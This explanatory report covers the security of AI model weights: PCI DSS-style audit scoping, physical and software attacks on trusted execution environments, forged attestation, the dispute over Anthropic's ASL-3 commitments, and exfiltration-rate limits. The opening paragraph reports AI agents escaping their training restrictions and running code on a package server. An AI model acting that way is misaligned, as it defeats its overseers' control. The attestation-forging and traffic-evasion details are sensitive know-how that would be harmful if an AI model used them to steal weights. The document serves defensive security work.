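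Attackers can use the same methods. Nanos and colleagues' account of the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face describes how OpenAI's agents first escaped their restrictions during training. The agents ran their own code on Artifactory, a server that supplies software packages, and later used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to gain more control. Package servers and Linux kernels are in the TCB of many inference systems.

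Public vulnerability (CVE) counts do not yet show a general surge. Nanos and colleagues saw no clear effect of AI on counts for NVIDIA's GPU driver, CUDA, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker. They did find an increase among members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI. Counts also rose across NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software, though greater use of that software could explain the rise. CVE counts may also lag behind discoveries, because reviewers have more reports than they can handle.

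A small TCB is still an advantage when searching for flaws becomes cheaper. Suppose code has one flaw per thousand lines, close to the known rate in Caliptra, and an AI scan finds half of them. The scan would miss 25 flaws in a 50,000-line loader and about 1,000 in a two-million-line kernel. Many would be harmless, but an attacker needs only one that works. The loader's owner could also finish repairs sooner, with 25 confirmed flaws to fix instead of 1,000.

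Auditors do have the advantage of being able to check code before it reaches finished products. MacDonald and colleagues' agents have checked more than 800 proposed code changes in three root-of-trust projects over four months. Early checks matter most for hardware and permanent start-up code, because manufacturers cannot repair flaws in them once they have made the chip. A model owner can run the same checks on its loader before approving each version, but it has to rely on the manufacturer to check closed GPU firmware and most of CUDA.

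## How does PCI DSS keep the audited part small, and does that work for model weights?

A small trusted loader reduces the code that somebody has to audit. Companies that take card payments have worked for about two decades on the related problem of reducing audit scope, which is the set of machines, people and procedures that an assessor has to examine. Card numbers are like model weights in that a copy is as useful to a thief as the original, and copies tend to spread through a company.

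The *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, sets the rules for card data. The PCI Security Standards Council, an industry body founded by the large card companies, publishes it. Version 4.0.1 has 12 main requirements, such as controlling network traffic, encrypting stored card numbers, testing systems and keeping written security policies. The card companies and the merchants' banks decide which businesses must prove they comply. Version 4.0.1 was still current in June 2026, when the Council began work on the next version with its *Request for Comments PCI Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) v4.0.1*.

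### Which systems an assessor has to examine

The PCI DSS scope starts with the cardholder data environment, which consists of the systems, people and processes that store, process or transmit card data, plus any system with unrestricted network access to those systems.

The scope also includes anything else that could affect the security of card data. A login server may never receive a card number, but an intruder who controls it can create an account that reads them. The Council's examples include hypervisors, code repositories and the tools that install software. (Before version 4.0.1, this test often referred to the security of the environment. The Council reworded it to refer to the card data itself.)

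The Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) recommends assuming that everything is in scope until somebody shows otherwise. To take a system out, a company has to show that the system:

- handles no card data;
- does not share a network segment with systems that do;
- cannot connect to those systems, directly or through another machine;
- provides them with no security service, such as logins or software updates.

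This is a demanding test. Even an intruder with full control of an out-of-scope system must be unable to affect the card data.

Which of the requirements apply to a system in scope depends on what it does and where it is. A machine with a single, tightly limited connection to the card systems is in scope mainly so that the assessor can check the limit. The company has to review its scope every year, and the assessor checks the result. Testers try to break through the barriers at least once a year, or every six months if the company is a service provider.

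### How companies shrink the scope

On a flat network, where any machine can reach any other, one server that handles card numbers puts every server in scope. Segmentation divides the network with firewalls or similar controls so that most servers cannot reach the card systems. It is optional, but the Council strongly recommends it because it makes assessments cheaper and keeps card data in fewer places.

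Tokenisation replaces card numbers with stand-ins. In an example from the Council's *PCI DSS Tokenization Guidelines* (2011), the number 4959 0059 0172 3389 becomes the token 729129118523184663129. A protected database called the card data vault records which token belongs to which number. The rest of the company can use the token to look up an order or track a customer, but it is worthless to a thief. The vault becomes the most attractive target, and any system that can exchange a token for the real number stays in scope for the audit.

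A badly designed token may also reveal the card number. Suppose a company makes tokens by hashing card numbers, and its receipts show the first six and last four digits. A thief who has a token and the matching receipt for a 16-digit card has only six digits left to find, which leaves at most a million possibilities. A computer can hash all of them in seconds and find the match, unless the company adds a secret value to the calculation.

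With point-to-point encryption, the card reader encrypts the card number as soon as the customer presents the card, and only the payment processor's side can decrypt it. The shop's computers pass along ciphertext they cannot read.

In the example below, an invented chain of shops has 500 servers on a flat network. It first divides the network, then pays an outside provider to store the card numbers and issue tokens.

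| Servers | Number | Flat network | After segmentation | After tokenisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment servers, which send card numbers to the processor | 20 | in scope | in scope | in scope |
| Order and refund servers, which store card numbers | 60 | in scope | in scope | out |
| Shared login, logging and update servers | 20 | in scope | in scope | in scope |
| Everything else, such as email and warehouse systems | 400 | in scope | out | out |
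| Total in scope | 500 | 500 | 100 | 40 |

The 400 other servers can keep using the shared login servers, provided an intruder could not use those to reach the payment servers. The order and refund servers leave the scope only after they delete their old card numbers and are disconnected from the payment servers. They send tokens directly to the provider, which makes the refund but never returns the card number. If the chain ran the vault itself on five servers, the total in scope would be 45.

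Encrypting card data in the card readers would remove much of what is left to audit, because the payment servers would then only forward ciphertext. Merchants that have no access to unencrypted card data on any computer can use a short self-assessment form, the Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ P2PE* (2024). They still have to protect the card readers from tampering and lock up any paper records that show card numbers.

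### Does a smaller scope make companies safer?

There are good reasons to expect that shrinking the audited part helps protect card data. A company cannot lose card numbers that it no longer has. Working out the scope also forces it to find out where its card numbers are, which many companies apparently do not know. In the interview *Council CTO Discusses Scoping and Segmentation Guidance*, the Council's technology chief, Troy Leach, said that breach investigations kept finding companies that had not known they held card data.

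However, the Council says attackers commonly enter through systems that a company had declared out of scope, then work their way to the card data. It warns that segmentation is "not a silver bullet" and recommends securing the out-of-scope systems as well. Declaring a machine out of scope can do harm if managers take that as permission to neglect it.

The theft of about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target in 2013 fits this pattern. Target's chief executive said the company had been certified as compliant that September. Two months later, attackers entered its network with a login stolen from a heating and refrigeration contractor, then installed malware on the tills. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee concluded in 2014 that Target had apparently failed to isolate its most sensitive systems. Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor that disclosed a very large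 breach in January 2009, had also passed an assessment beforehand.

Defenders of the standard reply that a company can pass an assessment and stop complying a month later. In 2009 a Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found to be compliant when it was breached. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an investigator who knows an attack succeeded can usually find some requirement the company failed to meet. Checking compliance after a breach could therefore hardly ever count against the standard. A fairer test would compare breach rates at similar companies with wide and narrow scopes. The Council's guidance describes how breaches tend to unfold but does not make that comparison.

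Deleting data is safer than drawing a boundary around it. If the shop chain keeps card numbers on its order servers and relies on a firewall, one mistaken rule can expose them all, whereas deleted numbers can't be stolen from those servers even if the firewall fails. For a model owner, the equivalent is to delete spare copies of the weights before improving the defences around the remaining ones.

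### The same scope for weights

Applied to weights, the Council's rules would sort the machines roughly as follows.

| Position under the card rules | Equivalent for weights | What an intruder there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Handles the data | machines that train the model or first encrypt its weights; the loader's virtual machine and its accelerator | copy the weights from memory |
| Could affect its security | key server and its list of approved software | approve a malicious loader |
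| Could affect its security | build server, code repositories and the accounts that sign programs | add code that sends the weights out |
| Could affect its security | hypervisor administration | read the loader's memory, unless a TEE prevents it |
| Has a limited connection | the rest of the inference server | send the loader harmful requests |
| Holds only ciphertext | storage for the encrypted weights | copy a file that is useless without its key |

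The build server is easy to overlook because it never touches the weights. For card systems, the Council's *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures* (2024) says that if a company builds and installs software automatically, the scope includes the whole process: the repositories, the finished software and the accounts used to install it. It also says assessors should check that nobody can bypass the controls on installation. A hasty scoping exercise would leave out a package server like the one in the Hugging Face attack.

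AI agents that work on the build process belong in the scope too. In its principles for using AI in payment systems, the Council advises companies not to give AI systems cryptographic keys or let them build and release software without a person involved. It also recommends treating an AI system as a possible malicious insider when planning for attacks. A model owner whose agents write or review the loader's code has the same reasons for caution.

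The rest of the inference server is harder to classify as in or out of scope. Anthropic designed its loader so that the weights stay secret "no matter what the rest of the system does", provided the loader itself runs correctly. That goal is close to the Council's test for taking a system out of scope. But the inference server must send requests to the loader, and under the card rules any machine that can connect to a protected system is in scope, however narrow the connection.

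An assessor could reasonably include the inference server in the audit but examine only its connection to the loader. The assessor would test how the loader handles malformed requests and check any limit on outgoing traffic.

### When encrypted weights would still be in scope

Companies often hope that encryption will take data out of scope entirely. The Council confirmed in *How does encrypted cardholder data impact PCI DSS scope?* (2026) that encryption alone is not enough. The Council lists five situations in which encrypted card data, or the systems that handle it, remain in scope. Each has a fairly close equivalent for weights:

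| In scope under PCI DSS | Example with weights |
|---|---|
| Systems that encrypt, decrypt or manage keys | the loader and the key server |
| Encrypted data that is not isolated from those systems | a copy of the encrypted weights on the loader's own disk |
| Encrypted data on a system or storage device that also holds the key | a backup that contains both the encrypted weights and the key |
| Encrypted data in the same environment as the key | weights and key service in one cloud account |
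| Encrypted data that is accessible to an organisation with access to the key | a cloud provider that stores the weights and runs the key service |

Envelope encryption is compatible with these rules as long as the key encryption key is somewhere else.

The last row matters most for a developer that rents its machines. In *How does encrypted cardholder data impact PCI DSS scope for third-party service providers* (2026), the Council lets an outside company treat encrypted card data as out of scope if the company has no access to the keys or the unencrypted data. A firm that only stores backups can meet that condition, but it must still control who can access the files.

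A cloud provider's storage may be in scope, even if it holds only encrypted weights, when the provider also runs the inference servers. For example, a developer might keep encrypted weights in Amazon's storage and serve the model on Trainium. Even if the key server is elsewhere, Amazon runs the machines that decrypt the weights and may be able to read them there. If PCI DSS's rules applied to weights, the developer would have trouble arguing that Amazon's storage was out of scope. It would have a better case if it used a server whose processor and GPU both prevent the provider from reading the weights.

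### Design choices that follow

The easiest way to reduce the audit scope is to decrypt the weights in fewer places. Researchers who want to test a model can usually send requests to the serving system instead of loading their own decrypted copy, and backups can stay encrypted. Each machine that no longer holds decrypted weights leaves the scope, along with the people who administer it.

The machines that decrypt should have one narrow interface. Each additional route, such as a monitoring tool or a remote login, brings whatever is at the other end into scope. In an example from the Council's 2017 guidance, administrators connect from a designated workstation to a single intermediate machine, using a separate account and a second proof of identity, and can reach the card systems only through that machine. The workstation stays in scope, but the rest of the office network can be left out.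 A model owner could protect its key server in the same way.

Code that changes often should run outside the protected machines. Under PCI DSS, adding software to the card environment or making a major upgrade may count as a significant change, which triggers extra checks. If a company updated its serving software weekly and its loader twice a year, running both on the protected machines would mean deciding whether each of 54 changes a year was significant. Keeping the serving software outside would reduce that number to two.

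### Where the comparison breaks down

Tokenisation works because most of a shop's computers only need to recognise a card, not charge it. An accelerator needs the real weights, and any substitute that produced the right answers would itself be worth stealing. The closest thing to a token is the model's name, which employees and customers can use to send requests but which is useless to a thief without permission to use the service. Using the name removes copies of the weights from the rest of the company, but it doesn't protect the weights on the servers that answer the requests.

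Segmentation can't take the servers that run the model out of scope. If a hypothetical developer has 10,000 servers and 4,000 of them serve its best model, segmentation can remove at most the other 6,000. At least 40% of the developer's servers stay in scope, compared with 8% for the shop chain, and that minimum rises as the model becomes more popular.

The number of servers matters less if they are identical. PCI DSS lets an assessor test a sample, but the sample has to include every type and combination of component in use. A few dozen servers might be enough to represent 4,000 identical ones. The mixed fleet in the earlier example had 120 approved combinations of hardware and software, so its sample would need at least 120 servers. Variety also makes it harder to work out what is in scope. In its 2024 guidance, the Council warns that cloud providers use different names for similar services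 and that these may work differently.

Attestation gives model weights an advantage over card data in an audit. The Council encourages assessors to test every item automatically where that is quick, and a key server automatically checks a machine's attestation report each time the machine requests the key. An assessor could therefore concentrate on the key server's rules and records instead of visiting machines. But if a chip doesn't sign a report about itself, the assessor would still have to rely on the provider's records.

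Point-to-point encryption has no full equivalent for model weights either. It shrinks a merchant's scope because another company does the decryption, whereas a developer that serves its own model decrypts the weights itself. That developer is closer to a merchant that decrypts its own card data. The PCI Security Standards Council (2022) requires such a merchant to keep its decryption systems, card-reader locations and other card systems separate from one another. If the developer gave its weights to a cloud company to run, the scope would move to that company without shrinking.

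A single breach is also more damaging for model weights than for card data. A thief who breaks into one shop's tills gets that shop's card numbers, and the banks can cancel the cards. A breach of any one of the 4,000 servers could expose the complete model, or a large part of it if several servers share one copy, and there is no way to cancel stolen weights. If every part of a serving fleet holds the same weights, dividing the fleet doesn't limit the damage from a breach the way dividing card data among separate environments does.

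Model weights also face different attackers from card data. The main threat to card data is criminals who want to make money and will often move on to an easier target, which a state that wants one particular model can't do. The Council calls PCI DSS a minimum set of requirements, and it has to be affordable for ordinary shops. A scope diagram is still useful against a state because it shows which people and machines to defend, but passing a PCI-style assessment would be weak evidence that the defence would hold.

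### Who would do the assessing?

Card companies can require businesses that handle card data to be assessed against a common standard by trained assessors. The nearest equivalents for weights are RAND's security levels and the SL5 Task Force's draft standard. Both describe protections in detail, but RAND is a research institute and the task force is a non-profit, so neither can require a developer to undergo an assessment. General security audits such as SOC 2 cover some of the same protections but have no specific rules about where weights may be decrypted. The PCI Security Standards Council's AI principles cover AI systems used in payments, not the theft of models.

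A common standard would help most with cloud providers. Under PCI DSS, a provider can undergo one assessment a year and share the evidence with all its customers, or take part in each customer's assessment. The provider and customer also have to agree in writing who is responsible for what. The customer must check that the assessment covered the services it uses, so it can't rely on the provider's certificate alone. A developer that relies on Google's or Amazon's hypervisor needs much the same evidence, and without a shared standard it has to negotiate with each provider separately to get it.

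The card industry also publishes a list of payment software that independent assessors have checked. Using listed software does not make a company compliant, because the company may have configured it badly, and customised software needs a deeper review. A similar list of audited loaders could spare several developers from paying for the same review. But each developer would probably adapt the loader to its own chips and serving software, and those changes would need their own reviews.

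Anthropic said in 2025 that it was exploring arrangements in which other parties would check the trusted code and run their own key servers. If an outside organisation refused to approve a new version of the loader, its key server would not release the key, so the organisation's role would go beyond a yearly inspection. This would add protection for weights only if a machine needed approval from both the developer's key server and the outside one.

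## Do the protections hold against physical access and the cloud provider?

A key server, whoever runs it, can only check the reports that machines send it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone who has opened one server sign false reports. It was the third physical attack on processor TEEs in a few weeks, after Battering RAM and WireTap.

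### Three attacks on the memory connection

All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket and carries everything the processor writes to that module. The processor encrypts a TEE's data before writing it, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same location always produces the same ciphertext. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* identifies this as the root cause of all three attacks. Suppose the processor stores the number 5 at some location and the interposer records 83. When 83 appears there again, the attacker knows that the number is 5 again, without needing the encryption key. The TEE.fail team recovered secret keys from such patterns.

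Battering RAM and WireTap are physical attacks on servers with DDR4 memory, the older generation. Battering RAM defeated Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP with a device that cost about $50, and WireTap recovered an attestation key from SGX. The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail was the first such attack to work on DDR5, the memory in current servers. This exposed Intel's TDX, which runs only on DDR5 machines, to this kind of attack.

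The equipment for the TEE.fail attack, some of it second-hand, costs less than $1,000, according to CyberInsider. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes about three minutes and that the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel. A cloud provider already has both physical access and kernel control, because it owns the servers and runs the host's software. A technician who can open a server but can't log in to it would need an accomplice or a software flaw.

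Most seriously, the team extracted the key that signs attestation reports on SGX and TDX, in some cases from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. On SEV-SNP, it extracted other cryptographic keys despite Ciphertext Hiding, a recent AMD feature that stops the host's software from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. The feature doesn't affect an interposer, which reads the wires directly.

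### How a stolen processor key defeats the GPU's report

NVIDIA's GPUs sign their attestation reports with their own keys, which TEE.fail did not extract. The attack could still undermine the GPU's attestation, because in joint attestation only the processor's signature links the GPU's report to the server.

An attacker who has the processor's signing key can forge that link. They can take a genuine report from a protected GPU in any server, add its hash to a false processor report, and claim that an approved loader requested it. Both signatures are valid, so the key server encrypts the weights' decryption key with a public key the attacker chose. The attacker does not need to run the approved loader or put the weights on the GPU that supplied the report. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers could use extracted keys to run AI workloads without TEE protection while NVIDIA's confidential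 computing appeared to be in use.

The stolen key also doesn't have to come from a machine at the model owner's cloud provider. An attacker could buy an ordinary server with a suitable Intel processor and extract its key at leisure in their own building. Guards at the data centre don't prevent this unless the key server accepts only known machines, as Apple's record of its servers at Google would allow, because the attacker then has to reach one of those machines.

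Even then, somebody has to notice the intrusion before the owner can revoke the machine, with the delays that revocation across a fleet involves.

### What the manufacturers replied

SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Both companies treat physical attacks on the memory connection as outside the protection their TEEs offer.

The exclusion is defensible on engineering grounds. Intel and AMD designed TDX and SEV-SNP mainly against an attacker who controls the host's software, and a remote administrator cannot fit an interposer. Removing the weakness would also take extra memory and slow memory access, because the processor would have to mix a fresh value into every encryption and check that nobody had put old data back. But a model owner who buys confidential computing to keep the provider out may not realise that the guarantee doesn't cover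 someone who opens the server. The guarantee also falls short of RAND's SL4, which requires the TEE to withstand physical attack.

Hardware that arrived in 2026 probably doesn't change this yet. Google's TPU 8tx will have an AMD host, and it will share the weakness if that host encrypts memory in the same way. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin uses NVIDIA's own processors, so a key stolen from an Intel chip couldn't be used to forge its attestation reports. However, NVIDIA advertises only that the system protects its memory, and a deterministic cipher would fit that description. An independent test with an interposer would be much better evidence than NVIDIA's description.

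Weights are better protected against a probe once they reach a GPU like the B200 than while they are in the host's memory. An interposer needs a socket, and the B200's memory is inside the same package as the GPU, where attaching anything would be much harder. This doesn't help if the attacker uses a forged report to obtain the key to the weights.

### Attacks that need no access to the building

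Several side-channel and related attacks need only software on the host. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp (2023), the first software-only attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection, and TDXdown and Heckler (2024), which affected TDX. In February 2025, Google disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors checked microcode signatures. An attacker could use it to load malicious microcode underneath SEV-SNP.

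HyperTheft (2024) comes closest to weight theft. It extracted model weights by watching how the ciphertext in memory changed. It relied on the same repetition as the interposer attacks, but did not require opening the server. Ciphertext Hiding defends against this kind of software attack.

Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with new firmware or microcode, and the owner can then stop releasing keys to machines running the old version. This does not work for physical attacks on deterministic encryption, because no version is safe from them.

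### The dispute over Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for the first time. They belong to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under the security part of ASL-3, Anthropic undertook to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy listed who counted:

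| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorist organisations | state programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| corporate espionage teams | about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop novel attacks |
| internal employees without access to systems that process weights | insiders who have such access or can request it for a limited time ("sophisticated insiders") |
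| state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | insiders whom a state has compromised |

Anthropic did not exclude sophisticated insiders in general until 14 May, about a week before it activated ASL-3. Before then, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision, but the dispute that followed centred on this change.

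Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the case against the company in November 2025. His argument has four steps:

1. Corporate espionage teams are in scope, and the policy contains no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Customers can use Claude in many of these companies' cloud regions, so its weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
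3. With a senior executive's approval, an espionage team at one of these companies would have almost unlimited physical access. It could alter access logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights, because most of the safeguards that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend are not standard in data centres.

He concluded that Anthropic was probably in breach of its own policy, but he thought the attack unlikely and did not call the company reckless. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He suspected that Microsoft's data centres were weaker and exposed the weights to more attackers, but said he was not confident of this.

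Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied, "We do extend ASL-3 protections to all of our deployment environments". He said the company had made no exceptions for cloud providers and could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka then asked whether Anthropic was confident that no provider could extract the weights even with an executive's backing. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May change addressed the concern.

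Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said directly that the scenario was out of scope. He cited a US government definition of an insider that includes people outside a company's staff, and he doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. With models at this level, he worried most about terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

Habryka objected that almost nobody would read "insiders" to include a competitor's employees. He estimated that this reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and that he did not think thousands of people at the partners had such access. But the policy defines them by access to the systems that process the weights, and Karnofsky could not explain that wording.

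Karnofsky's narrower definition creates a different problem for Anthropic. An executive or technician who can reach a server but has no authorised access to the weights no longer counts as a sophisticated insider, so the exclusion does not apply to them. He guessed that such people would find the weights difficult to steal, but he was not confident of it. He said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version.

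The two sides also disagreed about motive. Habryka imagined that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that stealing Claude's weights would make Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, and that the chance of detection was under 10%. The expected gain would be 3% of the company's value, so at a 10% chance of detection, the theft would be profitable unless being caught cost Microsoft more than 30% of its value. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that this was not an ordinary business calculation, because the theft would be a felony and executives could go to prison. Habryka countered that Volkswagen staff had cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks.

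Habryka has the better argument about the policy's text. It names corporate espionage teams without qualification, and its list of attackers refers to insiders as "internal employees". Karnofsky is probably right that a large cloud company would rarely risk such a theft, but that doesn't show that an attempt would fail, and neither he nor Clinton publicly claimed that it would. Habryka inferred the protections on a server that runs Claude from public documents and did not examine one.

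### What the 2026 policy commits to

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version committed the company to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. The version effective from July (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

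| Capability of the model | Anthropic's own plan for security | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Can significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | a strong argument that individuals and small teams cannot cause catastrophe with stolen weights |
| Can replace scarce experts in developing novel weapons of this kind | at least ASL-3 protections for more kinds of use | security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
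| Can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | ambitious security research projects, and central logs of all critical AI development | security roughly at SL4, and protection even against insiders with the highest access |

Anthropic says it cannot commit unilaterally to the right-hand column. A cloud provider's leadership is a much stronger attacker than the individuals and small teams in the first row. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends defending against the strongest plausible attackers, except that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to defend their weights against one another. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, the recommendation might again not cover Habryka's scenario.

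The company also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to record noteworthy departures from its stated protections. About once a year, it will pay for an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review does not cover the results of those procedures, so it would not establish whether a technician at a cloud provider could copy the weights.

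A separate roadmap, which the company can change, contains more concrete targets. Anthropic (2026) added goals for data-centre physical security and platform security in October 2026 because it was building its own data centres and running more servers without a provider's virtualisation. It aims to complete a strong majority of its listed security improvements by July 2027. It has also built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and plans to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future", but it gave priority to other work over the matching physical controls.

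Full confidential computing has a less certain place in these plans. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the roadmap, includes a February list of candidate research projects, one of which was a study of whether the company could use confidential computing throughout model research and development. By April, Anthropic had instead chosen the prototype of isolated working and a method of checking that outputs come from a particular set of weights.

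### What still helps when attestation fails

Guarding the building is the obvious defence against an interposer. An attacker who needs only three minutes still has to enter the hall, open the right rack and handle the memory without being noticed. Locked racks, cameras and a rule that nobody works on a server alone make this harder. In a rented data centre, however, the guards work for the provider. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras there or access logs that the provider could not alter, and he noted that a provider could mislead the company about where a server was. A developer that runs its own building controls the guards, but it has to defend the site against outsiders and its own employees.

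Two-person control means that no single employee can access the weights or change the system that protects them. Anthropic named two-party authorisation among its ASL-3 controls in May 2025. Under its more detailed plans from 2024, staff would have no permanent access to the weights and would need a hardware security key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval for temporary access. The company also planned to set up decoy weight files that would raise an alarm if an intruder opened them.

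Requiring two people to approve access helps only to the extent that they are independent. If one administrator in a hundred would accept a bribe, the chance that two chosen at random would both accept is one in 10,000. Most of that advantage disappears if an executive orders both of them to cooperate. The second approval protects more if it comes from another organisation, for instance if a provider's technician can open a rack only after the model owner has removed the weights from the server.

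Independent reviewers can check whether an operator follows such rules by comparing entry logs with repair records, interviewing staff and trying to get into the building themselves. A review makes a secret arrangement among a few employees more likely to fail. It protects much less against a decision by the whole company, because management could follow the rules during the review and change them afterwards. NCC Group made the same exception for Google. To guard against such a decision, a model owner relies mainly on contracts, criminal law and the provider's fear of losing its other customers.

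### How long it takes to send out a terabyte

Weights are large and most answers are short, so a limit on outgoing traffic can slow a theft without affecting customers much. Anthropic included limits on outgoing bandwidth in its ASL-3 protections. If a thief sends S bytes from n servers, each with a limit of r bits per second, the time in seconds is

t = 8S / (n × r)

The 8 converts bytes to bits. For one terabyte (10^12 bytes) from one server at 10 megabits a second, t is 8 × 10^12 / 10^7 = 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

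| Method of theft | Data sent | Combined rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server at the limit | 1 TB | 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days |
| One server, after rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits | 250 GB | 10 Mbit/s | 2.3 days |
| Ten servers, each sending a different part | 1 TB | 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
| Ten servers, after rounding | 250 GB | 100 Mbit/s | 5.6 hours |
| 4,000 servers | 1 TB | 40 Gbit/s | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
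| One server at a tenth of the limit | 1 TB | 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |

Rounding damages the model a little, but a thief may accept that. Ordinary lossless compression keeps every digit but removes less data. If it removed 30%, one server would need 6.5 days.

A thief gains more from using several servers than from compressing the weights, and identical machines make this easy because they share the same software flaws. The owner therefore needs a limit on outgoing data for the whole fleet as well as one for each server. The fleet limit is hard to set because 4,000 busy servers legitimately send a lot of data. An alarm that compares each server's traffic with the number of tokens it has produced would be more sensitive than a fixed limit.

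The limit for each server can also be much lower than 10 megabits a second. A server producing 10,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, would send only 0.32 megabits of answers a second, although encryption and formatting add to this. At a limit of 0.5 megabits a second, one server would take 185 days to send out a terabyte.

A patient attacker can defeat a limit by staying below it. Traffic at a tenth of the allowance may look like ordinary variation, and 93 days is not long for an intelligence agency with access to a server. A cap on the total amount of data works better against such an attacker than a cap on speed. Under RAND's SL5 ceiling of 50 gigabytes a month, a terabyte would take 20 months to copy, and the rounded version would take five. The delay helps only if someone searches for intruders in the meantime. If the owner restarts each server from a clean image every week, an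 attacker who needs 93 days has to break in again more than a dozen times.

The device that enforces the limit should be separate from the servers, so that an intruder on a host can't switch it off. In a rented data centre, the provider usually owns this device and could raise the limit for its own purposes. Someone inside the building can bypass the network and carry data out on a thumb-sized drive, which can hold a terabyte.

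A forged attestation report also gets around a limit on data leaving the inference servers. The attacker receives the decryption key on a machine elsewhere and then needs only the encrypted file, which comes from storage. A low speed limit on storage is impractical because storage has to send whole models quickly whenever servers start. The owner can instead restrict which addresses storage will send the file to, and raise an alarm when a copy goes anywhere else.
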